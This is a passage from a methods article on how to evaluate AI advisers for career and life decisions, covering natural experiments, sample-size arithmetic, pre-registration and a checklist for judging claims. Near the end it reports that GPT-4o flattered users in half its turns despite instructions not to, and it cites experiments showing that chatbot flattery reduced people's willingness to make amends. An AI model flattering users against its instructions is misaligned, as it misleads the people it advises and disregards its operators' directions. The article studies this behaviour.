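| Days at the campus gym per year | +2.2 | +0.8 |

The simple comparison suggests that the programme saved money and got people exercising. The trial found no clear effect on any of the three outcomes, and its 95% interval for the effect on monthly spending runs from about −$64 to +$169. The non-randomised estimates for spending and running fall outside even the trial's 99% intervals. The estimate for gym visits falls just inside the 95% interval, so it could be right.

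In the year before the programme began, participants' medical care had cost $1,384 less on average than non-participants', and they were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have entered one of the running events. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the bias. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, reports that 7.2% of participants left their jobs during the first year, compared with 15.4% of non-participants. In the trial, 10.8% of everyone with access left, compared with 12% of the comparison group. Someone who plans to leave has little reason to join a weight-loss class at work, and personnel records do not show who plans to leave.

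The trial's results also ruled out 84% of 112 earlier estimates of how wellness programmes affect medical spending and absence. They ruled out 21 of the 22 estimates from earlier randomised trials too, so self-selection is probably not the only reason for the discrepancy. Jones and colleagues found signs that journals were less likely to publish studies that found no significant savings.

The bias could make AI advice look better or worse than it is. People who are comfortable with new technology may earn more than others whatever a chatbot tells them, and people who ask about debt at two in the morning may be in more trouble than their records show.

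### Predicting what would have happened

Better data can reduce the bias. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, linked the records of 105,216 people in US job-training programmes to tax records covering 327 million adults. They trained a machine-learning model on people who had not joined a programme. It predicted each person's later earnings from five years of past earnings, their industry, age, family and neighbourhood. The researchers then applied the model to participants:

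estimated effect = participants' average actual earnings − their average predicted earnings without the programme

The researchers then correct for errors in the model's predictions. If the model predicts $500 too little for non-participants who closely resemble participants, the researchers subtract $500 from the estimated effect.

None of this accounts for traits missing from the records, such as motivation. Chetty's team measured how much error those traits cause by applying the method to the participants in 37 randomised trials and comparing the results with the trials' own estimates. The table shows three examples, with effects on annual earnings two to five years after people joined.

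| Programme | Trial estimate | Estimate from predicted earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up United (training and an internship for young adults) | $9,627 | $10,116 |
| Per Scholas (a technology course in New York) | $8,747 | $8,497 |
| Paid Work Experience (subsidised jobs in Los Angeles) | $2,004 | $1,913 |

These three match better than most. Across all 37 trials, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.93, but the typical gap was $2,333, partly because the trials have chance errors too. After allowing for those errors, Chetty and colleagues estimated the method's typical total error at $2,073, compared with $2,126 for the trials. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.) The predictions are biased, but using far more people reduces their chance error enough to make up for it.

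Work histories were essential. The typical bias was $13,021 with only neighbourhood data and $1,717 with all the data. A simpler method from the 1980s, which used one year of past earnings and a few personal details, had a typical bias of $4,485.

Evaluators can also use the method to track a programme as it changes. The estimated gain in earnings two years later was $5,198 for people who joined Year Up United in 2007, $12,000 for those who joined in 2017 and $9,077 for those who joined in 2022. An evaluator could compare successive versions of an AI adviser without starting a new trial each time. This would work only if the bias stayed much the same, and it might not, because early users of a new technology often differ from later ones.

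### Why the method may not work for AI advice

Social Finance, which is involved in the project, says the estimates are as reliable as those from randomised trials. That fairly describes the average error for training programmes, but estimates that are reliable enough to evaluate a year of training may not be reliable enough to evaluate a chatbot. Chetty also has an interest in the methods' success, because he leads an organisation that uses them to invest in training programmes.

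The margin of error for one estimate is about $4,063 either way. That is acceptable for a programme that raises earnings by $10,000. But if an AI adviser raised the pay of someone on $40,000 by 5%, the gain would be $2,000, which the method could not reliably distinguish from zero. A larger study would help only a little, because the bias alone produces a margin of about $3,400 at any sample size.

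Nobody knows how large the bias would be for AI advice. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* explains that the measured error applies only to similar programmes, and that other fields need trials of their own. Trials of AI advice have mostly measured how people feel over weeks or months, so they can't be used to check predictions of later earnings. A handful of new trials would give only a rough answer. Chance makes an estimate of the typical bias uncertain by at least 12% or so with 37 trials, and by about a third with five.

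People also choose when to ask. Adults often start training just after losing a job, and the model did not account for this because it used only data from before the year they started. Its earnings predictions were too high for that year, then became accurate again as people recovered from the job loss. Events that lead people to ask a chatbot for advice, such as a divorce or a diagnosis, may have more lasting effects. Good news can also bias the estimate. Someone who asks whether to accept a better-paid job already has the offer, so the method could credit the chatbot with a pay rise that was coming anyway.

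Chetty's team cites a study of Facebook advertising by Gordon and colleagues in which similar machine-learning methods gave badly biased estimates of the adverts' effects, despite a huge dataset. The researchers didn't have the bidding data Facebook used to decide who saw each advert. With AI advice, the missing information would be whatever made people ask for it. Some of that may be in their chats, but non-users have no chats to compare.

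### Natural experiments

Researchers can instead look for natural experiments, which are events or rules like the plant closures in the first section. Each one depends on an assumption that researchers can test but never fully prove.

| What changes who gets the advice | Assumption | A check | A threat with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An office assigns clients to advisers by surname or rota | Each adviser gets similar clients | Compare clients' backgrounds before they meet the adviser | Software may send harder questions to a stronger model |
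| A service opens in some areas before others | Outcomes in all the areas would have followed the same trend | Compare trends before the launch | People in the waiting areas already use other chatbots |
| A service has an age or income limit | People just above and just below the limit are alike | Look for an unusual number of people just on the eligible side | Users can lie about their age or borrow an account |
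| A service breaks down | The timing has nothing to do with users' problems | Compare users with those at the same hour in other weeks | Users can ask a rival chatbot or try again later |
| A country bans a chatbot | Outcomes there would have moved in line with its neighbours' | Test for an "effect" on a date before the ban | Users can get around the block |
| A company suddenly changes its model | People who asked just before and just after are alike | Compare their questions and backgrounds | The company may change several features at once |

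Canaan and colleagues have used near-random assignment to study college advisers, and Mulhern has used a similar method to study school counsellors. Suppose a school assigns students with surnames from A to F to one counsellor and those from G to M to another. If one counsellor's students graduate more often year after year, better guidance is a likely reason. This comparison measures how much counsellors differ, but because every student has one, it can't show whether having a counsellor is better than having none. An AI company creates the same kind of comparison if it divides users between two models to balance server load.

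### Staged launches and eligibility limits

A staged launch can show the effect of having an adviser at all. Suppose an AI careers service opens in Leeds, and the share of job seekers in work after six months rises from 50% to 54%. In Sheffield, where the service has not yet opened, the share rises from 47% to 50%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 4 − 3 = 1 percentage point. Because this comparison covers all job seekers in each city, it also includes non-users who lost out on jobs to users in the same city.

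Goldman and Gracie's study of Communities In Schools used the programme's staged launch to measure its effects on graduation and earnings. Directors of the local programmes said that funding and staffing determined when a school got a coordinator, rather than a sudden change in how its students were doing. To check whether families moving to be near the programme had affected the estimates, the researchers also assigned children to middle schools according to the first elementary school they attended, and found similar results. Evaluators of an AI service could likewise classify people by where they lived before its launch.

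Limits on who may use a service can also help estimate its effect. If a free AI adviser is open only to people below an income limit, 30% of people just below the limit might use an AI adviser, compared with 10% of people just above it. Dividing the jump in outcomes at the limit by 0.20, the difference in use, then gives the effect of use, but only for people near the limit. Encouragement designs use the same calculation.

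An age limit of 18 is less useful because everyone eventually passes it. Someone who turned 18 last month has had only a month more access than someone who turns 18 today, and a year from now that difference will hardly matter. Turning 18 also brings other changes, such as being able to borrow money.

### Outages, bans and sudden changes

A chatbot outage affects few decisions. Suppose one stops 2% of users from asking for advice, but four-fifths of them ask later or elsewhere, so only 0.4% of users go without. If advice would have improved their outcomes by 0.1 SD, the average loss across all users is 0.0004 SD, and a study would need nearly 100 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

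The company's logs could make an outage much easier to study by identifying the people whose requests for advice failed. A fifth of them would go without advice, so the average loss across the group would be 0.02 SD. Detecting that loss by comparing them with people who asked at the same hour a week earlier would take about 39,000 people in each group. Even so, an outage is best suited to studying decisions with a deadline, such as whether to appeal against a benefits ruling by midnight.

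On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users there until Italy lifted the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban, but acknowledged that developers in these countries might differ. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work. It also found no clear sign of differences in trends before the ban.

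*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but short-lived fall in output, and attributed the recovery to users who got around the block. It supported this with data on Tor, a network that can hide a user's location. The two results may be compatible, because a drop that lasts a few days can disappear in an average over several weeks. A ban that people can evade within days would be of very little use for measuring effects of life advice that take months to appear.

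A ban also affects a whole country at once. If unemployment in Italy had risen that April because a large employer closed, a study of 100,000 Italians could not have separated the effects of the closure from those of the ban any better than a study of 1,000. Researchers would need several bans, or several areas within a country, to average out such coincidences.

The Italian studies measured programmers' output. No published study appears to have used a ban, an outage or a change of model to find out what happened to users' jobs, health or relationships.

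A sudden change of model may be the most promising place to start. Suppose a company replaces a flattering chatbot with a more critical one overnight. Researchers could compare people who first asked about a conflict with their partner in the week before the change with those who first asked in the week after, and check how many couples in each group were still together a year later. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people less willing to make amends, and this comparison would show whether it also leads to more break-ups. Researchers should check that news of the change didn't attract a different kind of user.

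### What companies would have to share

Outside researchers can't study most of these events without the companies' help. They would need to know when each user gained or lost access, which model answered, what instructions the company had given it, and when requests failed. They would also need to know how the company chose who got a new version first, because if it chose its heaviest users, comparing them with everyone else would reintroduce self-selection.

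Researchers often wouldn't need to see the chats, because the company could run an agreed classifier on its own servers and share only broad labels, such as "asked about leaving a job" and "advised staying". Independent auditors could check the labels against chats from users who consented, because a company might prefer a classifier that missed its bad advice.

The US Census Bureau already links sensitive records in a way that could work for chats. In the training study, it replaced people's identities with protected keys, which made it possible to link 96.9% of participants to their tax records. The researchers worked inside the Bureau's secure system on data without names or other direct identifiers, and the Bureau reviewed the results before release.

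For AI advice, a statistics agency could receive names and birth dates from the company, replace them with keys, and attach the labels to employment or health records. The researchers would not see who the users were, and the company would not see the users' records. The agency should delete the identifying details after linking the records.

People can still be identified after their names are removed. A village may have only one 52-year-old teacher who asked about divorce in March, and her neighbours might recognise her in a detailed table. The agency should therefore group dates and places broadly and withhold results based on only a few people. The law should also bar the police, insurers and employers from using the linked data.

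Many chatbot accounts contain only an email address, so the agency would probably link fewer of them than in the training study. Paying customers would be easier to link because the company has their billing details, but they may be better off than other users. Asking permission first would respect people's privacy but further reduce the number of accounts linked. This reduction need not bias a comparison between people who sought advice before a change of model and those who sought it afterwards, as long as the people who agreed were similar in both groups.

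One company's records show only who used its own chatbot. If several companies sent records to the same agency, researchers could see whether someone who lost access to one chatbot had switched to another. The data-sharing agreement should let researchers publish their findings without any company's approval, or the public may see only the studies in which the advice worked.

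## A worked evaluation plan, from expected effect to decision

Anyone planning a trial has to guess the size of the effect, because smaller effects take more participants to detect. The best basis for the guess is earlier trials, including two of AI career advice that are similar to the one planned below.

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 working adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no help. Two weeks later, the coach group reported more progress than the group with no help, but not clearly more than the questionnaire group. The coach also helped people write more specific goals, so the groups were reporting progress on different kinds of goal.

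*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in writing. Those who talked to the AI ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. That could be a harm, or a sensible response from people whose plans were poor.

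The table puts both beside the main trials from earlier sections. Where possible, it gives the effect of the offer in SDs.

| Type of advice | Outcome | Effect of the offer | Measured after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer mentor, US, 1990s | Ever enrolled in college | +0.20 SD | Into adulthood | 18-month waiting list |
| Volunteer mentor, US, from 2018 | Violent behaviour | −0.27 SD | 4 years | Four-year wait |
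| Financial coaching, Dallas | Keeping a budget | about +0.21 SD | 1 year | No coaching |
| Homebuyer education, US | Serious late mortgage payments | No clear effect | 4–6 years | No free services |
| Message suggesting occupations, Netherlands | Employment | about +0.05 SD | 18 months | No message |
| Bob Emploi website, France | Any job | 0.00 SD | 18 months | No invitation |
| Coin toss saying "change" | Happiness | about +0.05 SD | 6 months | Coin toss saying "stay" |
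| One AI chat about a problem, UK | Well-being | −0.02 | 2–3 weeks | AI chat about hobbies |
| AI mental health app, Mexico | Mental health | +0.29 SD | Up to 6 months | Six-month wait |
| AI well-being app, US students | Positive feelings | +0.33 SD | 6 weeks | Waiting list |
| AI chatbot for mothers, US | Depression | No clear effect | 12 months | Monthly children's book |
| AI business mentor, Kenya | Profits | No clear average effect | About 5 months | Business guide |
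| AI career coach | Progress on goals | +0.33 SD | 2 weeks | No help |
| AI career coach | Progress on goals | +0.08 SD | 2 weeks | Written questionnaire |
| AI career reflection | Commitment to plans | −0.05 to −0.07 | End of programme | Same questions in writing |

The Dutch figure assumes that half of the comparison group had jobs. The figures in the last row are standardised regression coefficients. If the researchers standardised both variables, the gap between the two groups is about twice as large as these coefficients.

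The effects of 0.2 SD or more came from long or repeated help, or from outcomes closely tied to what the adviser worked on. Most were also self-reported and measured against a comparison group that got nothing. Lighter advice changed employment and happiness by at most 0.05 SD. An adviser for people considering a job change would resemble the lighter kind, and its comparison group would already have access to other chatbots.

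A reasonable planning range for the effect on life satisfaction is therefore 0.05 to 0.20 SD among people who use such an adviser because they were offered it. The plan below assumes 0.10 SD, or about 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is fairly optimistic given the results for job seekers.

### Why published effects shrink at scale

The effects in the table may be larger than a full-scale service would achieve. The best evidence on this comes from trials of nudges, which are small changes, such as reminders or simpler letters, that steer behaviour without bans or large payments. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared nudges reported in academic journals with those tested by two teams that work with US governments. The teams shared the results of all their trials, most of which had never appeared in a paper.

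The nudges published in journals raised the share of people who took the intended action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The government nudges, tested on over 23 million people, raised it by 1.4 points, about a sixth as much.

Much of the gap comes from which trials get published. The typical nudge in a journal had 484 people in its group, compared with 10,006 for the government teams. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers write up and publish only about one in ten academic trials that find no significant effect. Correcting for this cut the journal average to 3.2 points, although that estimate is imprecise. In the 2022 journal version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

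Selective publication exaggerates effects more when samples are small. Suppose an adviser's true effect is 0.05 SD and many teams test it with 200 people in each group. Only about 7% of the trials will find a significant benefit, and those will be the ones that overestimate the effect most by chance. If journals publish only those trials, the average published effect will be about 0.24 SD, nearly five times the true one. With 10,000 people in each group, over 90% of the trials would find a significant benefit, and the published average would be close to 0.05 SD.

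Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person. The government teams mostly sent letters and emails, and faced tighter limits on what they could change.

Software avoids one cause of shrinking effects at scale, because the millionth user can get the same adviser as the first, whereas a growing coaching programme has to keep finding good coaches. But trials give users support that a public launch would lack. In the trial by Cachia and colleagues, researchers told students to use the app at least twice a week. If 80% of the people offered an adviser in a trial use it, and each user gains 0.10 SD, the average gain is 0.08 SD per person offered it. If only 20% use it after launch, the average gain falls to 0.02 SD.

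Cutting every published effect to a sixth would be too crude. The Mexican trial had nearly 2,000 participants and named its main outcomes in advance, so selective publication probably inflates its result much less than that of a small trial. Expert forecasts aren't a reliable alternative. The median forecast for the government nudges was 4 points, almost three times the true figure, but experts predicted less than half the benefit found in the Mexican trial.

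### How many people the trial needs

Suppose a public employment service is deciding whether to provide a free AI adviser to employed people who are thinking of changing jobs. It offers the adviser to half of the participants, chosen at random. The others carry on as usual, which for many includes asking ChatGPT for advice. The main outcome is life satisfaction a year later.

With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages, measured in SDs, is √(2 ÷ *n*). For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, luck would push half of the estimates below that line. As the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), an 80% chance of a significant result requires a true effect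 of 2.8 standard errors. That gives the sample size:

effect = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

*n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ effect² = 15.7 ÷ effect²

The table applies the formula to the adviser, one complication at a time.

| Assumption | Calculation | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the adviser uses it, nobody else uses AI advice, and the effect is 0.10 SD | 15.7 ÷ 0.10² | 1,570 |
| The offer raises the use of AI advice by only 30 percentage points, so its effect is 0.03 SD | 15.7 ÷ 0.03² | 17,400 |
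| Answers from before the trial explain half of the variation in the outcome | 17,400 × 0.5 | 8,700 |
| One person in five drops out | 8,700 ÷ 0.8 | 10,900 |

The trial therefore needs about 21,800 people. Without adjusting for earlier answers, a team that stopped at the first row and recruited 1,570 people per group would have about a 13% chance of detecting the offer's true effect.

Take-up matters most because the required sample size is inversely proportional to its square. If the offer raised use by 60 points instead of 30, the trial would need only about 2,700 people in each group. The service could get closer to 60 points by recruiting people who don't already ask chatbots for advice, but the result would then apply only to them.

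The other two assumptions are also easy to get wrong. If answers to a single life satisfaction question have a correlation of 0.6 between surveys, the earlier answers explain 36% of the variation in the later ones, not half, and the required sample rises to about 14,000 people per group. The researchers should therefore ask the question twice before the trial and also record job satisfaction, health and income.

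Losing only one participant in five within a year would be a good result. The trial that Nepal and colleagues analyse lost about a fifth of its national sample during a programme of less than two weeks. Schimpf and colleagues analysed only 62% of the people they randomised, partly because they excluded those who failed attention checks. If the planned trial lost 40%, it would need about 14,500 people per group.

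### Why subgroups need far more

The employment service would probably also want to know whether the adviser works better for some people than for others. Suppose it compares equal numbers of younger and older workers. It estimates each group's effect from half the sample, and the difference between the two effects combines the random error in both. As Gelman shows, the standard error of this difference is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people.

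Realistic differences may be smaller than that. If the offer raises satisfaction by 0.0375 SD among younger workers and 0.0225 SD among older ones, the difference is 0.015 SD, half the overall effect of 0.03 SD. Detecting it would take 16 times as many people, or about 174,000 in each group. The planned sample would have only about a 10% chance of producing a significant result, and significant estimates would on average be more than three times the true difference.

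Gelman's figure of 16 depends on his assumption that the difference is half the overall effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* explains that the expected size of such a difference depends on its shape, and describes 12 types. If advice helps one half of the sample and harms the other, the difference between the halves is much larger than the average effect, so it is easier to detect. The planned trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.06 SD, such as a gain of 0.03 in one half and a loss of 0.03 in the other.

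*Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience* (Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari, 2025) reports a trial of job recommendations with over 1,250 participants. Recommendations based on skills seemed particularly effective for people who had little experience or whose previous job had suited them badly. This is plausible, because past jobs are a poor guide to what such people could do. But if the trial had three groups of equal size, it could reliably detect a difference in effect between two halves of the sample only if that difference was at least about 0.4 SD, or roughly 20 percentage points in the share who found work. The finding is therefore a weak basis for deciding who gets which recommendations, though it is a good reason to run another trial.

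### What to register before recruiting anyone

The researchers should publish their plan before the first person joins. The dates and thresholds below are examples.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | 21,800 employed adults who say they may change jobs within a year |
| Offer | A year's free access to the adviser, with one invitation and one reminder |
| Comparison | No new service until the 24-month survey, but no restriction on other chatbots |
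| Primary outcome | Life satisfaction from 0 to 10, 12 months after joining |
| Secondary outcomes | Progress on goals written before the trial; job changes; earnings from tax records |
| Serious harm | A fall of at least two points in life satisfaction; any suicide attempt or serious injury |
| Dates | Register in March 2027; recruit from April to September 2027; survey at 3, 12 and 24 months; publish the main result in December 2028 |
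| Main analysis | Compare everyone offered the adviser with everyone not offered it, adjusting for answers given before the trial |
| Subgroup | People with savings above or below three months' spending |
| Smallest effect to act on | 0.03 SD for the offer, or 0.045 points |
| Stopping rule | Safety reviews by an independent committee; no early stop for success |

The plan has only one primary outcome because each extra one increases the number of participants needed. A registered trial of AI career and training recommendations, *Job Seekers' Beliefs and Labor Market Demand*, lists five kinds of primary outcome, from knowledge of one's own skills to mental health. Testing five outcomes with Bonferroni's correction would require about 49% more participants than testing one.

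Another registered trial, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026), is a good model for the secondary outcomes. It plans to compare guidance from AI, from human counsellors and from both together. Six to nine months later, it will measure employment, earnings and how well people's jobs match the preferences they stated beforehand. The job-change trial could use the same measure of match, so that taking a pay cut for shorter hours would count in the adviser's favour if the person had said they wanted shorter hours.

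The main analysis fits this equation:

satisfaction at 12 months = *a* + *b* × (1 if offered the adviser, otherwise 0) + *c* × satisfaction before the trial + other earlier answers + chance

The estimate of *b* is the effect of the offer. Dividing it by the difference between the groups in the use of any AI advice gives the effect of use, under the assumptions described earlier for encouragement designs.

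#### The smallest effect worth acting on

If only cost mattered, the threshold could be tiny. Suppose the adviser costs £20 for each person offered it, including staff to deal with emergencies. At the official value of £15,920 for a one-point rise in life satisfaction lasting a year, the adviser would pay for itself if it raised average satisfaction by 0.0013 points, or less than 0.001 SD, over that year.

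No survey could reliably measure an effect that small, because slight differences in who replies could produce it. If 80% of one group and 79% of the other answered, and the extra people who answered were all extremely satisfied or all extremely dissatisfied, the estimate could be wrong by about 0.03 SD. That is the worst case, but it makes 0.03 SD a sensible minimum effect for a decision based on a survey. The service would have to accept the risk of rejecting a smaller benefit that was worth the money. It should also spend heavily on getting equal response rates and check the result against tax records.

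With the planned sample, the 95% interval would extend about 0.021 SD on either side of the estimate. The service could commit in advance to three responses:

- If the whole interval is above zero and there is no sign of added serious harm, provide the adviser.
- If the whole interval is below 0.03 SD, don't provide it.
- If the interval includes both zero and 0.03 SD, keep the adviser as a pilot and combine the result with those of other trials.

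An adviser with a true effect of 0.03 SD would have an 80% chance of meeting the first condition's interval requirement, and an adviser with no effect would have the same chance of meeting the second condition.

#### Safety checks

The first safety review could happen once 2,000 people in each group have answered the three-month survey. If 140 people in the comparison group have become at least two points less satisfied, the cautious threshold described earlier would trigger a closer look if at least 162 people in the advised group had done so. By the end, the trial could reliably detect a rise in serious deterioration from 7% to about 8.1%.

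Stopping early for success would save little. The first 12-month answers arrive in April 2028, more than six months after recruitment ends, and evaluators would still need the later surveys to see whether the benefit lasts.

The researchers should also check that the adviser does what its designers intended. Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 conversation turns from the career-reflection trial and an earlier version with students. GPT-4o followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised people in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter, and almost never gently challenged them, although it was supposed to.

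The people the AI pressed most often to decide ended the programme with the most doubt. The pressure may have caused the doubt, but the AI also asked again when people hesitated, so those who were already doubtful would have been pressed more. For a job-change adviser, it would be worth randomising whether the AI accepts "I haven't decided" the first time someone says it.

#### Cost per unit of benefit

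If the offer raises satisfaction by 0.045 points for a year and costs £20, the cost of one point for one person for a year is:

£20 ÷ 0.045 = about £440

The interval for the effect of the offer is 0.009 to 0.051 SD, so the cost could be from about £260 to £1,500. This range is far below £15,920. If the benefit lasted only six months, these costs would double.

The service should also compare the adviser with other ways of spending the same money. Baier plans to do this in a Kenyan trial, judging whether AI can replace counsellors by what each costs to deliver.

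The trial would cost about £650,000 if surveys, payments and administration came to £30 per person. That is a lot for a study, but offering the adviser to a million people would cost £20 million.

### Four possible results

Suppose the trial finds that 84% of users call the adviser helpful, but the effect of the offer on life satisfaction is 0.00 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Dividing that interval by the 30-point gap in use gives −0.07 to 0.07 SD for people who used AI advice because of the offer, which rules out the hoped-for 0.10. The service should then not provide the adviser as a way to improve people's lives, even if users rate it highly.

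An evaluation is quite likely to find high ratings but little or no improvement in outcomes. In the trial by Schimpf and colleagues, people rated the AI coach 0.52 SD higher than the questionnaire right after using it, but the gain in goal progress was only 0.08 SD and could have been chance. Luettgau and colleagues asked people in the British trial whether the advice they had followed made them feel better. People who had discussed a personal problem gave much the same answers as people who had chatted about hobbies.

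The evaluators would next find out where the adviser failed. If both groups changed jobs equally often and moved to similar jobs, the advice probably didn't change many decisions. If the advised group made different choices but was no happier, the advice itself needs to be improved.

#### An early gain that fades

In a second version of the results, the offer raises satisfaction by 0.06 SD at three months but only 0.01 SD at 12 months, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03. Under the registered plan, these results do not show a lasting benefit from the adviser, and the researchers should not present the three-month result as the main finding.

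The early gain could still be valuable. If it was 0.06 SD from the start until month three and then fell steadily, people offered the adviser gained an average of about 0.04 SD over the year, or 0.06 points of life satisfaction, at a cost of roughly £320 per point. This calculation depends on what happened between surveys, so a further trial should survey people every month or two.

The researchers should also check when people changed jobs. Suppose 30% of the advised group and 20% of the comparison group had changed jobs by month three, but 45% of each group had done so by month 12. The adviser would have led people to move sooner without increasing how many moved within the year, and the comparison group's satisfaction would have caught up as its members moved too. If more of the advised group had still moved by month 12, the gain in satisfaction might instead have faded because the novelty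 of a new job wore off.

#### A zero average with winners and losers

A third possibility is that the average effect is zero because people with at least three months' savings gain 0.05 SD and people with less lose 0.05 SD. If the two groups are the same size, the interval for the difference between them runs from about 0.06 to 0.14 SD, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A loss of 0.05 SD across the whole group with less savings would mean that those who used AI advice because of the offer lost about a quarter of a point each.

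This result is credible because the researchers named savings in advance instead of searching for a subgroup afterwards.

The service should not launch the adviser for everyone just because it did no harm on average. The service could offer it only to people with savings, but the difference in results may be due to something related to savings, such as a partner's income or a more secure profession. It would be better to change the adviser so that it asks about savings and discusses how to look for a new job before leaving the old one. A new trial could then randomly assign people with little saved to the old version, the new version or no adviser.

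#### A null result that says very little

Suppose a smaller organisation runs the same trial with 150 people in each group and no adjustment for earlier answers, and finds an effect of 0.02 SD with an interval from −0.21 to 0.25. Dividing by the 30-point gap in use gives an interval for users of about −0.69 to 0.82 SD. That range includes serious harm as well as benefits larger than any in the table at the start of this section, so the trial doesn't show that AI advice makes no difference.

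This result rules out hardly any effects, unlike the first invented result, which was also "not significant" but ruled out any benefit large enough to act on. The organisation should report the interval, call the result inconclusive and publish it so that later researchers can combine it with others. Even ten trials of this size combined would give an interval of about ±0.07 SD, too wide to detect an effect of 0.03 SD. The organisation might do better to join a larger trial, or to test something with a bigger expected effect, such as whether a reminder gets people to act on advice.

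### A checklist for other people's claims

Most people who need to judge an AI adviser will be reading someone else's claim about it. These questions catch the most common problems:

- Did chance decide who got the adviser? The job site ZipRecruiter published a report titled *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer*, which also acknowledges that nobody has yet established a causal link. People who use AI in their job search may be stronger candidates anyway.
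- Is the outcome a change in someone's life, or an opinion of the adviser? The first key finding in FSC's *PathPilot Evaluation Report* (2026), about a Canadian AI careers tool, is that 73% of job seekers who used it found it helpful for exploring careers and none disagreed. That is a good sign for the design of the tool, but it doesn't show that anyone found a better career.
- Does the headline claim more than the outcome supports? DDI's *Digital career advisor boosts prospects for jobless, study suggests* reports the 44% rise in interviews in the Edinburgh trial. That trial found no sign of a rise in jobs.
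- What did the comparison group have? The AI career coach looked four times as effective against no help as against a questionnaire.
- Does the result include people who never used the adviser, stopped using it or didn't answer the last survey? If not, ask how many there were in each group.
- How long after the advice did the researchers measure the outcome? Two weeks may be enough for a plan to call a recruiter, but not for a career change.
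- How wide is the interval, and does it exclude effects that would matter? This applies to claims of failure as much as to claims of success.
- Did the researchers name the main outcome and any subgroups before they saw the data? A public registration with a date makes this easy to check.
- Would the organisation have published a bad result? Ask a company for all its trials of the adviser, not just the best one.
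- Is the adviser on offer the one in the trial? A newer model, fewer reminders or a different kind of user could each change the effect.
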